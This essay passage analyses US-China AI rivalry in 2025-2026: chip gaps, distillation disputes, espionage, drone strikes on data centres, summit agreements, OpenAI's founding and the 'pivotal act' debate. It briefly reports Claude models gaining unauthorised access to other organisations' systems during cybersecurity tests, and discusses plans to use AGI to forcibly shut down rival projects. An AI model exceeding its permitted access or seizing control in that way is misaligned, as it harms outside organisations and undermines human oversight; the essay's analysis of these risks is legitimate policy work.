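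Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies also release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Beijing would probably not allow this if it thought those models would decide the balance of power.

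A shortage of chips could also explain this behaviour. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' approach to competition to both industry constraints and government policy. A company without enough chips for the largest training runs has good reason to compete on price and openness instead. China's present conduct is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with as much computing power as the United States.

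Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. American executives say much the same, so officials in each country could argue equally well that the other is racing. But in both countries, a company's ambition to build superintelligence does not show that its government plans to do so.

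Rendall and colleagues infer from the loosening of the chip controls that the American bid has also been inconsistent. China may therefore have responded mildly because it has heard claims of dominance but has not yet seen a determined attempt at a monopoly.

### How far ahead the United States is

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculates this gap from benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The cybersecurity gap matters more for the balance of power than a general average, because cyberattacks are among the first ways AI could threaten another state.

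Neither figure measures the whole American lead, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese laboratories may have some too. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial but says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. If progress comes to depend more on computing power, perhaps because AI systems do most of the research, the gap in models could widen again.

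A three-month lead is far less than the roughly two years Aschenbrenner wanted. If American companies paused for six months while Chinese developers continued at their current pace, China would end the pause three months ahead. But part of that pace may come from learning from new American models, in which case the pause would slow Chinese developers too.

China can still hope to catch up while the lead is this small, so its mild responses since 2025 are weak evidence of how it would react to a large lead.

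### Copying and espionage

A developer can learn from a rival's model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

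By July, American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American approach "AI hegemony", said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones, and that some were the best in the world in certain fields.

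The timing does not rule out copying, because a developer can collect a competitor's answers until shortly before its own release. The second argument is better, because a model that leads its field is unlikely to have got there by copying alone. The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, and noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to those models. China Daily's editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) adds that a voluntary American testing scheme agreed in August exempts Chinese open-weight models. Both sources are Chinese and are arguing China's side, but American companies clearly find these models useful.

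Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, and companies would do it even if nobody wanted a monopoly, so it is probably not a response to talk of dominance. But rivals could not distil a model that an exclusive project kept them from querying. They would have to do their own research or steal the leader's, so closing off access would make espionage more valuable.

In the best-known espionage case, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up his own AI company in China. He began copying the files in May 2022, five months before the first major chip controls, so those controls cannot have been his original motive. No foreign government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American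 model, but a careful thief would leave no public trace, so this is only weak evidence that it has not happened.

### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

In January 2025, as its R1 model became famous, DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services. Chinese security researchers traced some of the traffic to IP addresses in the United States. Hackers routinely work through other people's computers, so the addresses do not identify the attackers, and no government has been publicly shown to be responsible. The attacks disrupted a public service, not the training of a new model, so they did little to slow DeepSeek's research.

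Local groups across the United States have opposed new data centres, and the investor Kevin O'Leary alleged on Fox News that Chinese money was funding some of the groups in Utah. According to China Daily's August editorial, he later admitted that he had no evidence, and the network apologised on air. The incident shows that people may readily blame a rival for a setback with domestic causes. A government that made the same mistake about a failed training run might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

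In March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage to these commercial cloud facilities disrupted banks and other businesses. Iran's Fars news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the support such centres might give enemy military and intelligence work.

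The following month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards responded to American threats against Iranian power stations by threatening Stargate, the large AI data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. In both cases, Iran seems to have wanted to hurt the United States and its partners during a war. Nothing suggests that it wanted to prevent an American AI monopoly, and it has no leading AI project to protect.

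The strikes still matter for forecasts of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that firing missiles at a data centre was far outside what governments accept. That is still true in peacetime, but a government has now hit commercial data centres with fairly cheap drones. It did so after a war had begun, which is when Delaney expected such attacks to become less outlandish. The data centres were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether anyone would dare to attack data centres in the United States or China.

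### What the 2026 talks achieved

Less than two weeks after Trump's remarks in Ireland, Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The leaders also launched a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

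The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The shared term makes Beijing less likely to misread American rules that use it, such as the November chip rule. But it leaves the two governments without an obvious name for the much more powerful systems that worry them most.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, while continuing to compete. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and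 discussed superintelligence without defining it.

An alert channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent some accidents. Chen notes that in September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. If such a model broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick warning would help, provided Beijing believed it. Shared testing methods could also help each government judge what the other's released models can do.

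None of these measures is known to limit how fast either country develops AI, or to give either one a way to verify that the other is holding back. In a trust dilemma, restraint depends on that verification. The talks have so far dealt mainly with accidents and misunderstandings, which are easier to discuss because neither side wants them. They have not covered what the United States would do with a decisive lead, or what it would offer China to accept one. NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

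### How fear of DeepMind helped to create OpenAI

Companies have also reacted to the prospect of a monopoly. Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public.

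Another email from the case shows that the same fear divided the founders. In September 2017 they were negotiating a new company structure, and Musk wanted control. Ilya Sutskever wrote to him, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He said they all feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

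These emails are good evidence that fear of one laboratory's monopoly helped create a competitor, because the founders wrote them privately, years before the lawsuit. But Altman had a reason to stress that fear, since he was trying to win over Musk, who already distrusted Google. The emails show that Hassabis's competitors thought he might want to be a dictator, but they are not evidence that he did.

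Other companies would probably have challenged DeepMind anyway, since AI promised large profits and Facebook had opened its own laboratory in 2013. But OpenAI sped up the race. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis. OpenAI's founders had feared a DeepMind monopoly, and their response put more pressure on DeepMind. They could reply that they got what they wanted, because several companies now compete at the frontier and none controls it. But the competition that prevented a monopoly is also a race, which advocates of a single controller want to avoid.

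### Does planning to take control make other laboratories hostile?

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a general argument about plans for a pivotal act, a single step that makes the world safe from dangerous AI. He considers a laboratory that plans to use its AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project, for example by hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots or threatening them until they stop.

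Critch argues that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other laboratories have reason to fear an organisation that intends to destroy their work, so they are less likely to share safety research with it or agree to slow down. The plan also makes it harder to hire trustworthy people, and those who do join may fight over who will control the AGI. He thinks its supporters overlook the alternative of using advanced AI to help other institutions, including governments, agree on rules and enforce them.

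Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of a pivotal act, effectively replied two months later in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that within about two years of one project becoming able to destroy the world, five others could too. Even if the first project were careful, one of the others would eventually be careless, so someone would have to stop them. He thought any act mild enough to be safe would be too weak to work.

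If Yudkowsky is right, hostility between laboratories may be worth accepting. But his argument is about what a laboratory might have to do once it has AGI, while Critch's is about the effect of planning it beforehand. Both could be right, in which case announcing the plan would leave the laboratory worse off even if the plan were necessary. Keeping the plan secret would avoid the early hostility only until someone leaked it, and competitors would then wonder what else the laboratory was hiding.

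OpenAI's founding supports Critch's prediction, since its founders acted on a mere suspicion about DeepMind. But the response to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 counts against a strong version of it. Altman and Musk both publicly agreed, although their companies compete fiercely and Musk had taken OpenAI to court. However, a company gives up nothing by agreeing until it has to slow down, and Amodei's proposal would still leave Chinese laboratories behind.
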